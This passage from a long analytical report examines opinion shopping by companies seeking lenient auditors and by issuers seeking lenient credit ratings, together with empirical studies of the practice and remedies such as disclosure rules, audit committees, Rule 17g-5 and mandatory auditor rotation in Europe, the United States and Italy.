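The figure of 17 percent depends heavily on a detail of the model. In the version Lennox used for his predictions, last year's opinion alone determines whether switching auditors improves a company's chance of a favorable opinion, as the table illustrates. He therefore counted every dismissal that followed an unfavorable opinion as shopping, and no others. Some of these companies must have had other reasons for dismissing their auditors. About 3.8 percent of companies with clean records dismissed theirs. If the same rate had applied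 to companies with unfavorable opinions, and if such opinions were about as common the year before as in the year studied, roughly 50 of the 142 dismissals would have happened anyway. The rest make up 11 percent of all dismissals. Some of those may have been by companies in financial trouble that changed auditors to save money. But the count also leaves out any company with a clean record that dismissed its auditor to avoid a first warning.

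The companies' own explanations do little to separate these motives. Only 163 of the 828 gave a reason for the dismissal, most often lower fees, and Lennox's result barely changed when he excluded them. Sakai (2025) found in *Empirical Study On The Disclosure Of Reasons For Auditor Switching* that companies in Japan that had just received a going-concern opinion tended to say that the auditor's term had expired.

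### Going-concern warnings after 2002

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the collapse of Enron, moved responsibility for hiring auditors from managers to independent audit committees. It also created a national regulator of auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Both changes should have made shopping harder. *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* (Newton, Persellin and colleagues, 2016) used Lennox's method and found that companies shopped to avoid going-concern warnings before the Act but not after it. Other studies using the same method found that shopping continued after the Act.

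| Study | American companies covered | Shopping to avoid a warning after the Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Newton and colleagues | Clients of the four largest audit firms, 2005–2011, about 11,000 company-years | No |
| Choi and colleagues | Public companies from 2004 onwards, 30,333 company-years | Yes |
| Desai and colleagues | Financially distressed companies with auditors of any size, 2004–2015 | Yes |
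| American Accounting Association | Distressed companies over nine years, 11,628 company-years | Yes |

Differences between the samples probably explain the disagreement. Newton and colleagues studied large and mostly healthy companies. Only 91 of their company-years came the year after a going-concern opinion, which is very little evidence for detecting attempts to escape one. Desai and colleagues included clients of smaller audit firms and found that shopping was more common among companies that moved to a firm outside the largest four. Newton and colleagues suggest instead that going-concern opinions came to matter less once auditors also had to report on internal controls. But a company near bankruptcy still has good reason to fear a going-concern opinion, because it needs its lenders to stay patient.

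A 2019 study by Choi, Chung, Sonu and Zang, as reported by the American Accounting Association, classified 57 percent of distressed companies as opinion shoppers. Of these, 16 percent received a going-concern opinion, compared with 28 percent of the rest. Among 142 companies that went bankrupt, 45 percent of the shoppers had received a clean opinion beforehand, compared with 19 percent of the others. Shopping fell sharply from 2004 to 2006, just after the PCAOB began work, and then returned to its earlier level.

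These comparisons may overstate what shopping achieves. The researchers counted a company as a shopper if it made the choice their model favored, whether that was to stay or switch. A company with a clean record that kept its auditor could therefore count as a shopper, while one that kept an auditor that had just issued it a warning could count as a non-shopper. Auditors tend to repeat last year's opinion, so the second company would be more likely to receive a warning even if neither had considered shopping.

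The evidence on later misstatements is harder to dismiss. Shoppers that switched auditors were more likely than non-shoppers to have misstated their accounts, while shoppers that kept their auditor were not. The study's published summary, *Opinion Shopping to Avoid a Going Concern Audit Opinion*, reports the same contrast for clean opinions given to companies that then failed. If the method only separated healthy companies from unhealthy ones, it would not obviously find more misstatements among those that switched. A new auditor has yet to recover its starting costs, so it may be easier to pressure, as DeAngelo's argument implies.

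In 2014, Choi and colleagues tried to separate honest disagreements from searches for an auditor who would give in. They looked at fees, since a company might have to pay more for an auditor willing to do so. Companies they classified as switching to shop paid their new auditors higher fees and had lower-quality accounts the following year. This supports the explanation that the companies were seeking an auditor who would give in, although an auditor might also charge more because a client is risky.

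Audit firms and offices that took on many companies switching auditors to shop for opinions also did poorer work for their other clients, according to the American Accounting Association. Selection would produce this pattern, since companies looking for leniency would choose auditors who are lenient with everyone. The higher fees suggest that auditors also cater to these companies, so companies may be both finding lenient auditors and paying them to be more lenient.

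### Internal controls

Since 2004, auditors of larger American companies have also had to give an opinion on internal controls, the procedures a company uses to keep errors out of its accounts. The opinion must be adverse if the auditor finds a "material weakness" that the company has not fixed by the end of the year. A material weakness creates a reasonable possibility that a serious misstatement would go unnoticed. A less serious "significant deficiency" does not require an adverse opinion. Deciding between the two takes judgment, so a company can argue for the milder classification and has a reason to look for an auditor who agrees.

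Newton and colleagues studied 11,361 company-years from 2005 to 2011, including 322 auditor dismissals. Auditors gave an adverse opinion in about 4 percent of cases. Companies tended to keep or dismiss their auditor depending on which choice had the lower chance of an adverse opinion in the study's model.

Newton and colleagues measured the difference between the two auditors both as the gap between the two probabilities and as the gap between the scores they converted into those probabilities. Across the full sample, both measures indicated shopping. When they excluded companies that had left for a smaller audit firm, so that every client stayed with or moved to one of the four largest, only the gap in scores still did. The gap in probabilities is the more natural measure of what a company stands to gain, so the evidence that companies shop among the four largest firms is weak.

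Local competition made a clearer difference. The gap in probabilities predicted dismissals only where competition was strong, as measured by comparing the market share of the auditor's local office with that of its closest rival in the same metropolitan area. Two other measures of competition gave the same result. This is consistent with the models of selection, in which every additional judge gives the client another chance.

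Newton and colleagues also compared 85 late dismissals, from the second half of the financial year, with 237 early ones, from the first half. Using the gap in probabilities, they found evidence of shopping in all nine versions of the test for late dismissals and in none of the nine for early ones. Of the companies that switched late, 54 percent went to an audit firm outside the largest four, compared with 33 percent of those that switched early. A late move to a smaller auditor therefore deserves a regulator's attention, though a company may also move late because a fee negotiation has failed.

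Many companies change auditors after an adverse opinion to improve. Ettredge and colleagues (2011) found that companies with adverse opinions on their controls were more likely to dismiss their auditors and to choose better ones. Newton and colleagues accept that this describes the average company. Their own result is a tendency across thousands of decisions, so many of the switches could have been made in good faith.

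They also examined 1,124 company-years in which the accounts later proved wrong although nobody had reported a material weakness. They found signs of shopping there too, so shopping may be one reason why auditors failed to report weaknesses in time. Reported weaknesses fell from 629 in the first year after the requirement to 141 in 2011. Shopping does not explain this fall, because the link between expected opinions and dismissals was no stronger in the later years.

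### Accounting estimates

An auditor can do a company a favor without changing the opinion. If a manufacturer decides that its machines will last 15 years instead of 10, it spreads their cost over more years and reports a higher profit now. An auditor who accepts the change can still give a clean opinion, so a study of opinions alone would miss the favor.

DeFond, Zhang and Zhao looked for such favors in research summarized by ECGI. They collected 8,484 company-years from 2004 to 2015, covering 1,809 auditor switches, and read the notes in which companies explained changes to their estimates. Changes that raised income and were at the managers' discretion appeared in 2 percent of company-years in the three years before a switch and about 4.5 percent in the three years after. The average size of these changes also more than doubled.

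A new auditor might prompt a company to reconsider all its estimates. To check this, DeFond and colleagues looked at changes in estimates that managers would have had no reason to shop for, either because the changes lowered income or because an outside event, such as the settlement of a lawsuit, had forced them. These changes became no more common after companies switched auditors.

Companies that raised their reported income after switching auditors were more likely to restate their profits downwards later, and their shares did worse. They were also more likely to have switched in the last quarter of the year or after a disagreement. An honest correction by a better-informed auditor should not make later restatements more likely, so these results count against that benign explanation.

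DeFond and colleagues could not tell whether the new auditors knew they were approving bad estimates. A new auditor knows less about the client and may accept a bad estimate by mistake. The result for investors is the same either way, but a regulator could punish an auditor who went along with the client, while one who was fooled needs more time or better access to the old auditor's work.

A later study, *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Auditors Who Allow Them to Opportunistically Report Positive News?* (2025), applies Lennox's reasoning to estimates that increase income. Managers were more likely to dismiss an auditor when doing so raised their expected chance of reporting such an estimate, and less likely when doing so lowered that chance. *The impacts of aggressive accounting choices on auditor changes* finds that companies with aggressive accounting often continued it after changing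 auditors, and that even companies with favorable opinions may shop. A regulator who investigates only companies with recent bad opinions would overlook shopping by companies with favorable ones.

### Changing the partner or the office

A company can also try to replace the people who judge it without changing audit firms. Carl Bass, an accounting expert at Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, questioned some of Enron's accounting. Andersen later removed him from the Enron account under pressure from Enron's managers. Investors would have seen the same firm's name on the audit report before and after his removal.

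In China the partners in charge of an audit must sign the report, so researchers can see when the partners change. *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2016) applied Lennox's method to 11,919 observations from 1998 to 2012 and found that companies obtained better opinions through changes of partner. This was more likely when the client was economically important to the audit firm. It was less likely when the audit firm was a partnership rather than a corporation, perhaps because its partners had more of their own money at risk. Companies that shopped successfully in this way also had lower-quality earnings.

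Chen and colleagues also compared the partners' records and found that, when a company's opinion improved after the change, the incoming partner was more inclined to give clean opinions than the outgoing one. This comparison is more concrete than a prediction about new auditors in general, but lenient partners would be overrepresented among the improved opinions even if audit firms assigned partners at random. The finding about important clients is better evidence of pressure, since random assignment would not favor those clients.

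The Chinese result may not apply elsewhere, because auditors in China faced fierce competition for clients and little risk of lawsuits during these years. In Spain, *Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) found that companies shopped successfully by changing audit firms, but found no evidence that they did so by changing audit partners.

American companies can switch to another office of the same audit firm, and the evidence on these switches favors the benign explanation. Using data from 2000 to 2017, Chen, Francis and Hou found that companies that avoided going-concern opinions this way later had better earnings quality than those that tried and failed, the opposite of what happened in China.

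These companies' low risk of bankruptcy and better earnings make it more likely that the new office understood the company better. Their preference for offices with few false alarms would not be reassuring alone, since an office that never warns anyone raises no false alarms. Smith School of Business' *Shopping for a Pretty Picture or An Accurate One?* reports that companies tended to move to larger offices with relevant expertise, and gives the example of a financial institution in Alberta that appointed auditors in Toronto, Canada's financial center. The audit firm also has a reason to refuse a move made only to get a softer opinion, because its reputation is at stake whichever office signs.

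Hou, who co-wrote the study, pointed out that a company could change offices within the same audit firm "under the radar", without the disclosure that a change of firm requires. He thought companies should have to disclose these moves too, even though the study had found them mostly harmless.

### What a prediction cannot settle

Lennox's method has to estimate an opinion that no auditor gave. The model uses the company's published figures and last year's opinion, but an auditor also sees contracts, forecasts and the managers' behavior. Its estimates of how new auditors behave come from companies that decided to switch, and these may differ from the companies that kept their auditor. If a new auditor recognizes good news that the published accounts do not yet show, as in Dye's account, the model will make that auditor look lenient when it is better informed.

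The test can also indicate shopping where there was none, because Lennox's model of dismissals had no separate control for the previous year's opinion. If companies often dismiss auditors after quarrelling over a critical opinion, and some of those companies then recover and get a clean opinion from the next auditor, the predicted advantage of switching will be associated with dismissal even if no company chose its new auditor for leniency.

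A different problem arises when one of the auditors competing for a client knows more about it than the others. *An Information-Based Theory of Auditor Switching* models a case in which the current auditor knows whether a client will be expensive or risky to audit and a rival does not. The rival is therefore most likely to win the clients whose difficulty it has underestimated, which economists call the winner's curse. Auditors are also more likely to approve a favorable report by mistake when the audit is difficult. As a result, companies that switch receive more favorable reports even though they did not look for a lenient auditor.

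This theory fits DeFond and colleagues' finding that bad estimates increased after a switch, since the researchers could not rule out that clients had fooled the new auditors. It fits less well with Choi and colleagues' finding that shoppers paid their new auditors more, because in the model, companies that switch expect to pay less.

Korean law provides an unusual check on the method. From 2000 it required companies on the main stock exchange to keep an auditor for three years, and from 2006 it required listed companies to replace an auditor after six. *To Hide Behind the Mask of Mandates* (2025) used data on companies that were free to choose, and estimated from it whether each of the others would have preferred to keep or replace its auditor. It then looked at 7,456 company-years in which the law had made the decision. The legal requirement matched the company's estimated preference in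 56.5 percent of them.

That is almost the same as the 57 percent of distressed American companies that Choi and colleagues classified as shoppers. The countries and models differ, so the match is partly coincidence. But the result shows that more than half of a sample can appear to be shopping in years when companies have no decision to make, so regulators should not read the 57 percent as the share of companies that looked for a lenient auditor.

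The Korean study finds signs of leniency among companies that had to keep an auditor they would have preferred anyway. These companies received more clean opinions, had more accounting irregularities, and more often rehired the auditor once they were free to choose. The clean opinions are weak evidence, because these companies were also more profitable and further from bankruptcy. The irregularities are stronger evidence, since healthier companies should have had fewer. In the 494 cases where the law forced a change, companies gained nothing from having their predicted preference met.

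Evidence about the auditor a company chose is more persuasive than a prediction about new auditors in general. DeFond and colleagues found that companies tended to move to auditors whose other clients were more likely to report estimates that raised income. The researchers could compare the auditor a company chose with one it had rejected, as Kronlund could with the agencies that rate bonds.

Neither the 2025 studies nor the earlier ones include both auditors' opinions of the same accounts, but a regulator can sometimes see both. An auditor dismissed a few weeks before the end of the year has often formed a view of the disputed item and may have written it down. Lennox's method can help a regulator decide which of several hundred dismissals to examine, but the dismissed auditor's papers are much better evidence of what it would have said.

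## Disclosing the search and guarding the choice

A dismissed auditor often knows what it would have reported, and American securities rules require disclosure of part of that knowledge. Disclosure is one of the lightest remedies for opinion shopping because the company still chooses its own auditor. Other light remedies move the choice from managers to independent directors, or let rival rating agencies examine deals they weren't hired to rate.

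### What a company files when it changes auditor

A US public company must report a change of auditor on Form 8-K, which announces important events between regular reports. According to Cooley's *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*, a law firm's guide, the company has four business days and cannot save the news for its annual report. Item 304 of Regulation S-K, part of the SEC's disclosure rules, sets the contents:

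- whether the auditor resigned or declined reappointment, or the company dismissed it
- any adverse opinion, disclaimer, qualification or warning about uncertainty in the auditor's last two annual reports
- whether the audit committee or the board recommended or approved the change
- any disagreement about accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit that was serious enough for the auditor to mention in its report if the company had not resolved it
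- certain other "reportable events", such as the auditor's telling the company that it could no longer rely on what managers said

According to SEC staff guidance, the last two items cover the two most recent financial years and the months until the old auditor left. The company must also disclose some earlier dealings with the new auditor, including advice on a disputed item or on the opinion the new auditor might give.

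The company must show the departing auditor its account and ask for a letter to the SEC stating whether the auditor agrees and, if not, where it disagrees. The company then files the letter publicly. The rules, which FindLaw reproduces in part, also refer to a letter in which the new auditor can correct the company's description of the auditor's advice.

Item 304 also covers what the old auditor would have said, which Lennox had to estimate. This part applies when a company changes auditors after a disagreement and soon afterwards accounts for a similar item in a way the old auditor would apparently have rejected. The company must describe the disagreement and state how the old auditor's method would have changed the accounts. The version for small companies in the Code of Federal Regulations (2008) limits this duty to material items. If Rietberg's manufacturer had moved $20 million of research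 spending to its subsidiary over the old auditor's objection, investors would learn how much lower its profit would have been under the old auditor's method.

Many filings contain nothing of this kind. In a 2008 example from PLI, a legal education organization, a company reported that its audit committee had engaged PwC and that it had not consulted PwC beforehand on any of the listed matters. Item 304 does not require a company to disclose which firms it consulted but did not hire. If Broadview had filed under these rules, it would have had to describe its dealings with the auditor that agreed with it, but not with the ones that refused.

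Lennox cites Smith and Nichols (1982), who found that share prices fell when companies disclosed disagreements with their auditors. Managers who own stock or options lose money when the price falls, which makes their threat to dismiss the auditor less believable. But it also gives them a reason to dismiss the auditor before it takes a firm position, while there is no disagreement to report. Lennox estimated that 17 percent of the dismissals he studied were opinion shopping, and those dismissals took place under these disclosure rules, so the rules had not ended the practice.

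Lennox suggests banning auditor changes late in the year, because that is when the dismissals he attributed to shopping occurred. Some companies would dismiss their auditors earlier instead, but they would have to guess what the opinion would be, and some would guess wrong. A ban would also need an exception for auditors who resign.

### Asking another firm first

A company can find out whether another firm would take its side before it dismisses its current auditor. *AS 6105*, a standard from the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, applies when another firm's client asks an accountant how to account for a specific transaction or what opinion its accounts might receive. The standard covers written reports, and also spoken advice if the accountant concludes that the client will treat it as an important factor in its decision.

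Before consulting the existing auditor, the accountant should explain to the company's managers why this is necessary, ask their permission, and ask them to let the auditor answer fully. The accountant may learn from the auditor how the company has treated similar transactions, whether managers dispute the auditor's recommendation, and whether the auditor has already reached a different conclusion. The PCAOB also tells accountants not to write reports on hypothetical transactions, because an accountant who doesn't know which company is asking can't find out whether its auditor has disagreed.

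Section 321 of the international ethics code for accountants has a similar aim. It treats a second opinion as risky when the accountant giving it lacks the facts that the existing accountant had. It suggests safeguards such as contacting the existing accountant, with the client's permission, and sending that accountant a copy of the opinion. If the client refuses permission, the second accountant must decide whether giving an opinion is still appropriate.

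An honest accountant should become much less confident in a favorable view after learning that an equally reliable auditor disagrees. But an accountant who wants the client's business can hear the objection and still agree with the client. When the accountant calls the existing auditor, that auditor also learns that the client is looking elsewhere, and may give way for fear of losing the client. Investors learn nothing from the call. If the company keeps its auditor, it has no change to report on Form 8-K, whatever the second firm said.

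### Audit committees

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made the audit committee of a listed company directly responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the auditor, including settling disagreements between the auditor and managers. The auditor reports directly to the committee. Committee members sit on the company's board but cannot otherwise be affiliated with the company or accept consulting or advisory fees from it.

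Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the auditor must tell the audit committee about the company's critical accounting policies before the audit report goes to the SEC. The auditor must also describe the alternative treatments discussed with managers and identify the one it prefers. A committee that reads these disclosures will know about a dispute even if the auditor later gives a clean opinion.

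Evidence on how audit committees handle opinion shopping predates the Act. Lennox examined 684 auditor dismissals from 1996 to 1998 at companies that had audit committees. Committees approved 37 of the 98 dismissals he attributed to shopping (38 percent), compared with 379 of the other 586 (65 percent).

If a filing did not mention approval, the audit committee could have objected to the dismissal or taken no part in it. Lennox used the number of committee meetings to distinguish the two. After allowing for company size, he found that committees met about as often in the year of a dismissal he counted as opinion shopping as in the year of any other dismissal, so he concluded that they had taken part and disapproved. But the dismissals he counted as shopping all followed unfavorable opinions. Companies that receive such opinions have other troubles to discuss, so their committees might have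 met often without considering the dismissal.

Nearly a quarter of committee members left in the year of a dismissal. Lennox found that more left when his model predicted that the committee had disapproved. The pattern was clear for independent members and not statistically significant for those with ties to the company. He offered two explanations:

- Members resigned because they did not want to be associated with opinion shopping.
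- Managers removed members who objected, so that they would have more control over the choice of auditor.

Directors outside the committee were no more likely to leave, which is evidence against a general boardroom upheaval. Companies did not disclose whether the committee members had resigned in protest or been pushed out, and a regulator would need to respond differently to each. If members resign in protest, their departure is a useful warning, and a rule could make them explain it. If managers push them out, members need protection from removal. In both cases the committee loses the people most likely to object next time.

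Shopping made up 30 percent of dismissals at the 92 companies without an audit committee and 14 percent at those with one, but Lennox found no significant difference after controlling for company size. The data include only dismissals that went ahead, not cases where a committee persuaded managers to keep the auditor, so the results understate what committees can achieve.

Since 2002, managers have formally been unable to dismiss an auditor over the audit committee's objection, but most of the later studies still found opinion shopping to avoid going-concern warnings. A committee may rely on managers to explain a dispute with the auditor, and its members can have ties that the rules miss. Lennox notes that companies would not usually disclose a committee member's friendship with the chief executive, and that Enron did not disclose contributions to organizations connected with two of its committee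 members.

### Letting rival agencies rate unasked

An issuer of structured finance could once prevent an agency from rating a deal by withholding information about the assets. In 2009 the SEC tried to remove this power by amending Rule 17g-5. The SEC's *Amendments to Rules for Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2019) describes the system, which has three steps:

1. An agency that an issuer has hired keeps a list of the structured deals it is currently rating, with the date it began each one, on a password-protected website.
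2. The issuer or its bank posts everything it gives the hired agency on another protected website, at the same time.
3. A rival agency can see both websites if it certifies to the SEC that it will use the information only for ratings.

The SEC hoped that rivals would publish lower ratings when a hired agency had been too generous, and that fear of this would help agencies resist pressure. CREFC, MBA and SIFMA's *Petition for Rulemaking to Amend Rule 17g-5 under the Exchange Act* (2025) reports that the three financial industry groups know of no unsolicited rating that has resulted since the system began in 2010. The groups want the SEC to abolish the posting requirement, so they have a reason to call it useless. But if there were many unsolicited ratings, critics could easily point to them. Another industry group had already told the SEC that very few rival agencies asked for access.

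The likely reason is money, since an agency that rates a deal unasked earns no fee, and a low rating may offend a bank whose business it wants. The rule also discourages agencies from looking at deals without rating any. CREFC, MBA and SIFMA explain that an agency that looks at ten or more deals in a year must rate at least 10 percent of them and maintain those ratings.

The SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission* puts the cost of compliance at about $14.1 million a year, with roughly 1,480 new deals. More than four fifths of that is for monthly updates on older deals. The industry groups add that people avoid speaking to analysts because they must post the substance of every conversation. This is inconvenient, but a written record of what a bank told each agency would help anyone investigating ratings shopping.

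The rule may have had benefits that don't show up in a count of unsolicited ratings. Kevin Duignan of Fitch said in Inside Mortgage Finance's *Securitization Players Endorse Unsolicited Rating Requirement, Differ on Specifics* that the agencies were now "all getting the same information". That would make it harder for a bank to give one agency a more favorable account than another.

Commentary may also be a more practical form of criticism than a full rating. FindKnowDo's *SEC Issues Annual Staff Reports on Credit Rating Agencies* reports that some agencies were already commenting on their rivals' ratings. In *The SEC's Office of Credit Ratings and NRSRO Regulation*, Kane (2020), who directed that office, asked whether agencies should be able to use the protected data for such commentary and whether the rule was working at all.

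### Disclosing preliminary ratings

To correct for selection, investors need to know which agencies an issuer approached. The hired agencies' lists contain part of this information, but only other agencies can see them.

Regulators have tried to make more of the search public. In 2008 Moody's, S&P and Fitch agreed with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, to disclose the mortgage securities that issuers submitted for initial review, and to charge for the review whether or not they won the job. By then there were almost no new subprime securities to rate, so the agreement had little chance to show results. In 2009 the SEC proposed making issuers in public offerings disclose preliminary ratings from agencies they did not use, but it never adopted the rule. European Union law requires agencies to disclose what issuers submit for initial review or a preliminary rating, even if the issuer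 then chooses another agency. It does not require them to disclose the rating they would have given.

American agencies must already prepare a disclosure form for some preliminary ratings, since the SEC includes "an expected or preliminary rating" among the actions that require one. But an agency has to make the form available only to people who can see the rating, as Kane explains, so the form for a private rating can also be kept from the public.

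Publishing the preliminary rating itself is harder, because it often describes a deal that no longer exists. Skreta and Veldkamp note that issuers rarely sell the exact product that an agency first rated, since the issuer and the agency negotiate the rating and the structure together.

Suppose a bank wants 80 percent of a $500 million pool to qualify as AAA, but the first agency will accept only 74 percent. The bank replaces $40 million of the riskiest loans and takes the revised pool to a second agency, which accepts 80 percent. Investors can't tell from the first agency's original answer how much the bank gained by switching. If the first agency would have accepted 79 percent of the revised pool, the bank gained one percentage point, but if it would have accepted 75 percent, the bank gained five.

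If the rule covered only ratings of the final deal, the bank could easily evade it by changing one loan after each rejection. Requiring disclosure for every version, however, could give investors too many minor drafts to read. A compromise would be to disclose each agency's last answer, the terms it applied to, and what the issuer changed afterwards. This still wouldn't reveal whether an issuer had used an agency's software to find the most lenient rating without asking an analyst.

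### What a reader needs to correct for selection

The following checklist compares what readers need with what the two American systems provide.

| What the reader needs | Auditor-change filing | Rule 17g-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Every judge the client approached, including those who gave only a spoken hint | The old auditor and the new one, but no others | Deals that each hired agency is rating, visible only to other agencies |
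| What the client asked each judge, and when | Disputed items, and some advice from the new auditor | The information given to hired agencies, visible only to other agencies |
| What each judge answered | The old auditor's recent opinions and any serious disagreement | Not included |
| What changed between one answer and the next | Sometimes, if the company later accounts for a similar item differently | Updated information about the deal, visible only to other agencies |
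| Confirmation from someone other than the client | A letter from the old auditor | The hired agency's list can confirm that it is rating the deal |
| Disclosure before readers rely on the opinion | Within four business days of the change | At the same time as the hired agency, but for other agencies only |

A reader who sees every answer can weigh them together. A reader who sees only the best answer and the number of judges has to correct for that selection, and the size of the correction depends on how much honest judges usually differ, which a regulator could estimate and publish. It also depends on how the client searched. The earlier figure for two agencies, 0.56 times the typical error in one rating, assumes the issuer always asks both. If the issuer asks the second agency only when the first rating is lower than the security deserves, the figure falls to about 0.48. The disclosure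 should therefore give the order of the requests and the client's reason for stopping.

None of this corrects for catering. In the earlier CDO example, even a complete record of the search would list only two AAA ratings. Investors would also need to know how far S&P had departed from its own model. Kane reported that the SEC's ratings office was considering whether more disclosure of such departures would help.

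Disclosure could increase the pressure to cater to clients. If an issuer must publish every formal answer it receives, it has more reason to persuade the analyst before the answer becomes formal. Audit clients can do the same, and a company that gets the opinion it wants without dismissing its auditor has no dismissal to report.

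## Rotation and joint audits

Disclosure does not change an auditor's financial incentive to please its client, because an auditor that is dismissed still loses years of future fees. Rotation legally limits how long one auditor or rater may serve the same client, so it has fewer future fees to lose as the limit approaches. In a joint audit, two independent firms sign one opinion and share responsibility for it, so the company has to satisfy both. Under either rule, the company normally still chooses its auditors.

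### What a time limit changes

In the earlier invented example, an auditor withheld a going-concern warning at the end of its first year to protect future profit of $50,000 a year for four years, or $200,000 in total. On average, issuing the warning would have cost it 60 percent of that profit, or $120,000, compared with $100,000 for withholding it.

Suppose the law makes the fifth audit the last. At the end of the second year only $150,000 of future profit remains, so a warning costs the auditor $90,000, and the auditor gives one. By the fifth year it costs nothing. Without a limit, an auditor that always expects four more years of profit keeps quiet every year.

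The limit has no effect in the first year, when the auditor still has all its starting losses to recover. The company can also still pick a lenient successor, and investors cannot infer a dispute from a switch that the law required. The Korean study described earlier is somewhat reassuring on this point, since companies gained nothing when the law forced a change they had probably wanted.

Some countries require only the partner in charge of the audit to rotate. This ends the partner's personal relationship with the client, but the firm keeps the client and its fees. Florio (2024), in *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation*, notes the European Commission's concern that a new partner is unlikely to criticize a colleague's past work. A new firm is freer to do so but has to learn the client's business from the beginning.

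A fixed term during which the company cannot dismiss its auditor deals with the threat more directly. The auditor in the example would then give the warning even in its first year. The term must also be non-renewable, or the hope of reappointment will have a similar effect to the fear of dismissal. But a company that has picked a lenient or bad auditor keeps it for the whole term.

### The law in Europe and the United States

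The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* (2014) requires listed companies, banks and insurers to change audit firms after ten years at most. It took effect in June 2016 and remains in force. The Commission originally wanted six years. Member states can set a shorter limit or allow a longer one. Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance* lists the extensions as up to 20 years if the company holds a public tender when the first limit expires, or 24 if it appoints joint auditors at that point. The outgoing firm may not return for four years. Audit partners must rotate after seven years.

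The minimum engagement is one year unless a member state sets a longer one, according to Accountancy Europe (2022). A separate EU directive bars companies from dismissing an auditor over a disagreement about accounting. But a company whose auditor serves one-year terms can wait a few months for the term to end and appoint someone else.

The United States has rotated audit partners since 1978, first every seven years and, since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, every five. In August 2011 the audit regulator, the PCAOB, asked for comments on rotating firms as well. Its inspectors had found audits in which the firm seemed to put managers' interests ahead of investors'. According to JD Supra's summary, the PCAOB reasoned that limiting how long a firm could audit the same client would stop it from turning each new engagement into "a long term income stream".

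Most of the 684 comment letters opposed the idea. In July 2013 the House of Representatives passed a bill to forbid the PCAOB from requiring firm rotation. The bill did not become law, but in February 2014 the PCAOB's chairman, James Doty, said the board had no "active project or work going on" to set a term limit, according to NYSSCPA's *PCAOB chair says board won't push on audit rotation*. American law still requires only partner rotation, but individual companies can face stricter rules. Cooley's *PCAOB Nixes Mandatory Auditor Rotation* reports that after the accounting scandal at WorldCom, the telecommunications company, its court-appointed monitor made it change audit firms every ten years.

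The EU has also tried rotation for credit ratings, though only for re-securitizations, which are securities backed by tranches of other securitizations. Under rules adopted in 2013, an agency can rate new re-securitizations of assets from the same originator for at most four years. It must then stop rating them for as long as it had been rating them, up to four years. Small agencies are exempt. Since 2019 a different EU law has banned most new re-securitizations, so the rotation rule has had very little to apply to and offers no real test of whether rotation improves ratings.

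### Italy's long experiment

Research on auditor rotation is plentiful but inconclusive. Florio reviewed 128 studies published from 2000 to 2022 and counted 43 that favored rotation, 41 that found it harmful, 33 that were neutral, and 11 with different results for audit partners and audit firms. Of the 80 that dealt only with rotating audit firms, just 28 came from places that had required it. Many of the others, especially in the United States, compared companies that had kept their auditor for different lengths of time.

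That comparison is a poor guide to compulsory rotation. Some American studies found more fraud and fewer warnings before bankruptcy in an auditor's early years. But where companies change auditors voluntarily, some of those with new auditors switched to get a softer opinion. Opinion shopping could therefore make new auditors look worse and rotation look like a mistake.

Italy avoids much of this problem because it has had mandatory audit firm rotation since 1975. For most of that time, a company appointed its auditor for three years and could renew the appointment twice, then had to hire another firm. Most companies kept their auditor for the full nine years.

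*Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, 2013) used this schedule to test whether the hope of reappointment makes auditors more lenient. If it does, auditors should be strictest in the last three years, when they cannot be reappointed. The study covered 171 listed companies from 1985 to 2004, all audited by large firms. It measured strictness by abnormal working capital accruals, the amount by which items such as unpaid customer bills and unsold stock exceed what the company's sales would normally require. A company can raise its reported profit by overstating these items.

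The measure was lower in the third term than in the first by 1.2 percent of sales, which would mean €1.2 million less of this kind of profit for a company with sales of €100 million. The reappointment explanation fits the results better than the possibility that auditors had learned the business by then, because learning should be fastest at the start and the averages for the first and second terms did not clearly differ. Lower accruals show caution rather than accuracy, so some auditors may have become stricter than the facts required.

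Errors seem to be concentrated in an auditor's early years with a client. Italy's stock market regulator suspended a small number of audit partners between 1992 and 2004, and 58 percent of the suspensions concerned auditors in their first three years with the client. First three-year terms made up 39 percent of the observations in the study's sample, which is only roughly comparable.

Cameran, Marra and Pettinicchio (2015), in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, also found that the quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a rotation. They measured the costs too:

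- Outgoing firms charged 7 percent more than normal in their final year, though they did not reduce their effort.
- Incoming firms charged 16 percent less than normal in their first year, while working 17 percent more hours. That is about 28 percent less per hour.
- Later fees were high enough to more than make up for the discount.

Rotation did not end low-balling, and may have made it more common by forcing companies to hold new contests. The study concludes that the Italian evidence does not support compulsory rotation.

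Both studies find that audits are weaker in an auditor's early years with a company, but they imply different remedies. Companies should change auditors less often if new auditors do worse because they lack knowledge, but a single fixed term would help if they do worse because they want to be reappointed. In 2006, Italy replaced its three renewable three-year terms with a single nine-year term, so companies could no longer change auditors every three years. It also began requiring a change of partner after six years.

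Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio (2020), in *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule*, studied the combined system of partner and firm rotation from 2006 to 2012. Their measures of distorted earnings fell by 26 to 36 percent when a new partner took over. Changing the firm as well brought no further measurable improvement, and investors seemed to trust earnings less after a firm change.

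Horton and colleagues suggest that partner rotation may work in Italy only because audit firms must rotate too, so the Italian results may be a weaker case for rotating partners alone than they appear. A partner who knows that a competitor will eventually inspect the files has more reason to correct a colleague's mistakes. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, by Gipper, Hail and Leuz, examined US partner changes from 2008 to 2014 and found little benefit from a fresh look, which is consistent with this explanation. But the two countries differ in many other ways, and Horton and colleagues could not test the explanation because Italy never had partner rotation by itself.

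Results from other countries are also mixed. Florio reports that audit quality fell under firm rotation in South Korea and Indonesia and improved after both countries dropped it. In South Africa, audit committee chairs who adopted rotation early found the new firm's questioning more useful than they had expected and the loss of the old firm's knowledge less harmful. Most of this research measures the quality of accounts rather than how companies chose the next auditor, so it provides little evidence on whether rotation gives companies more opportunities to shop.

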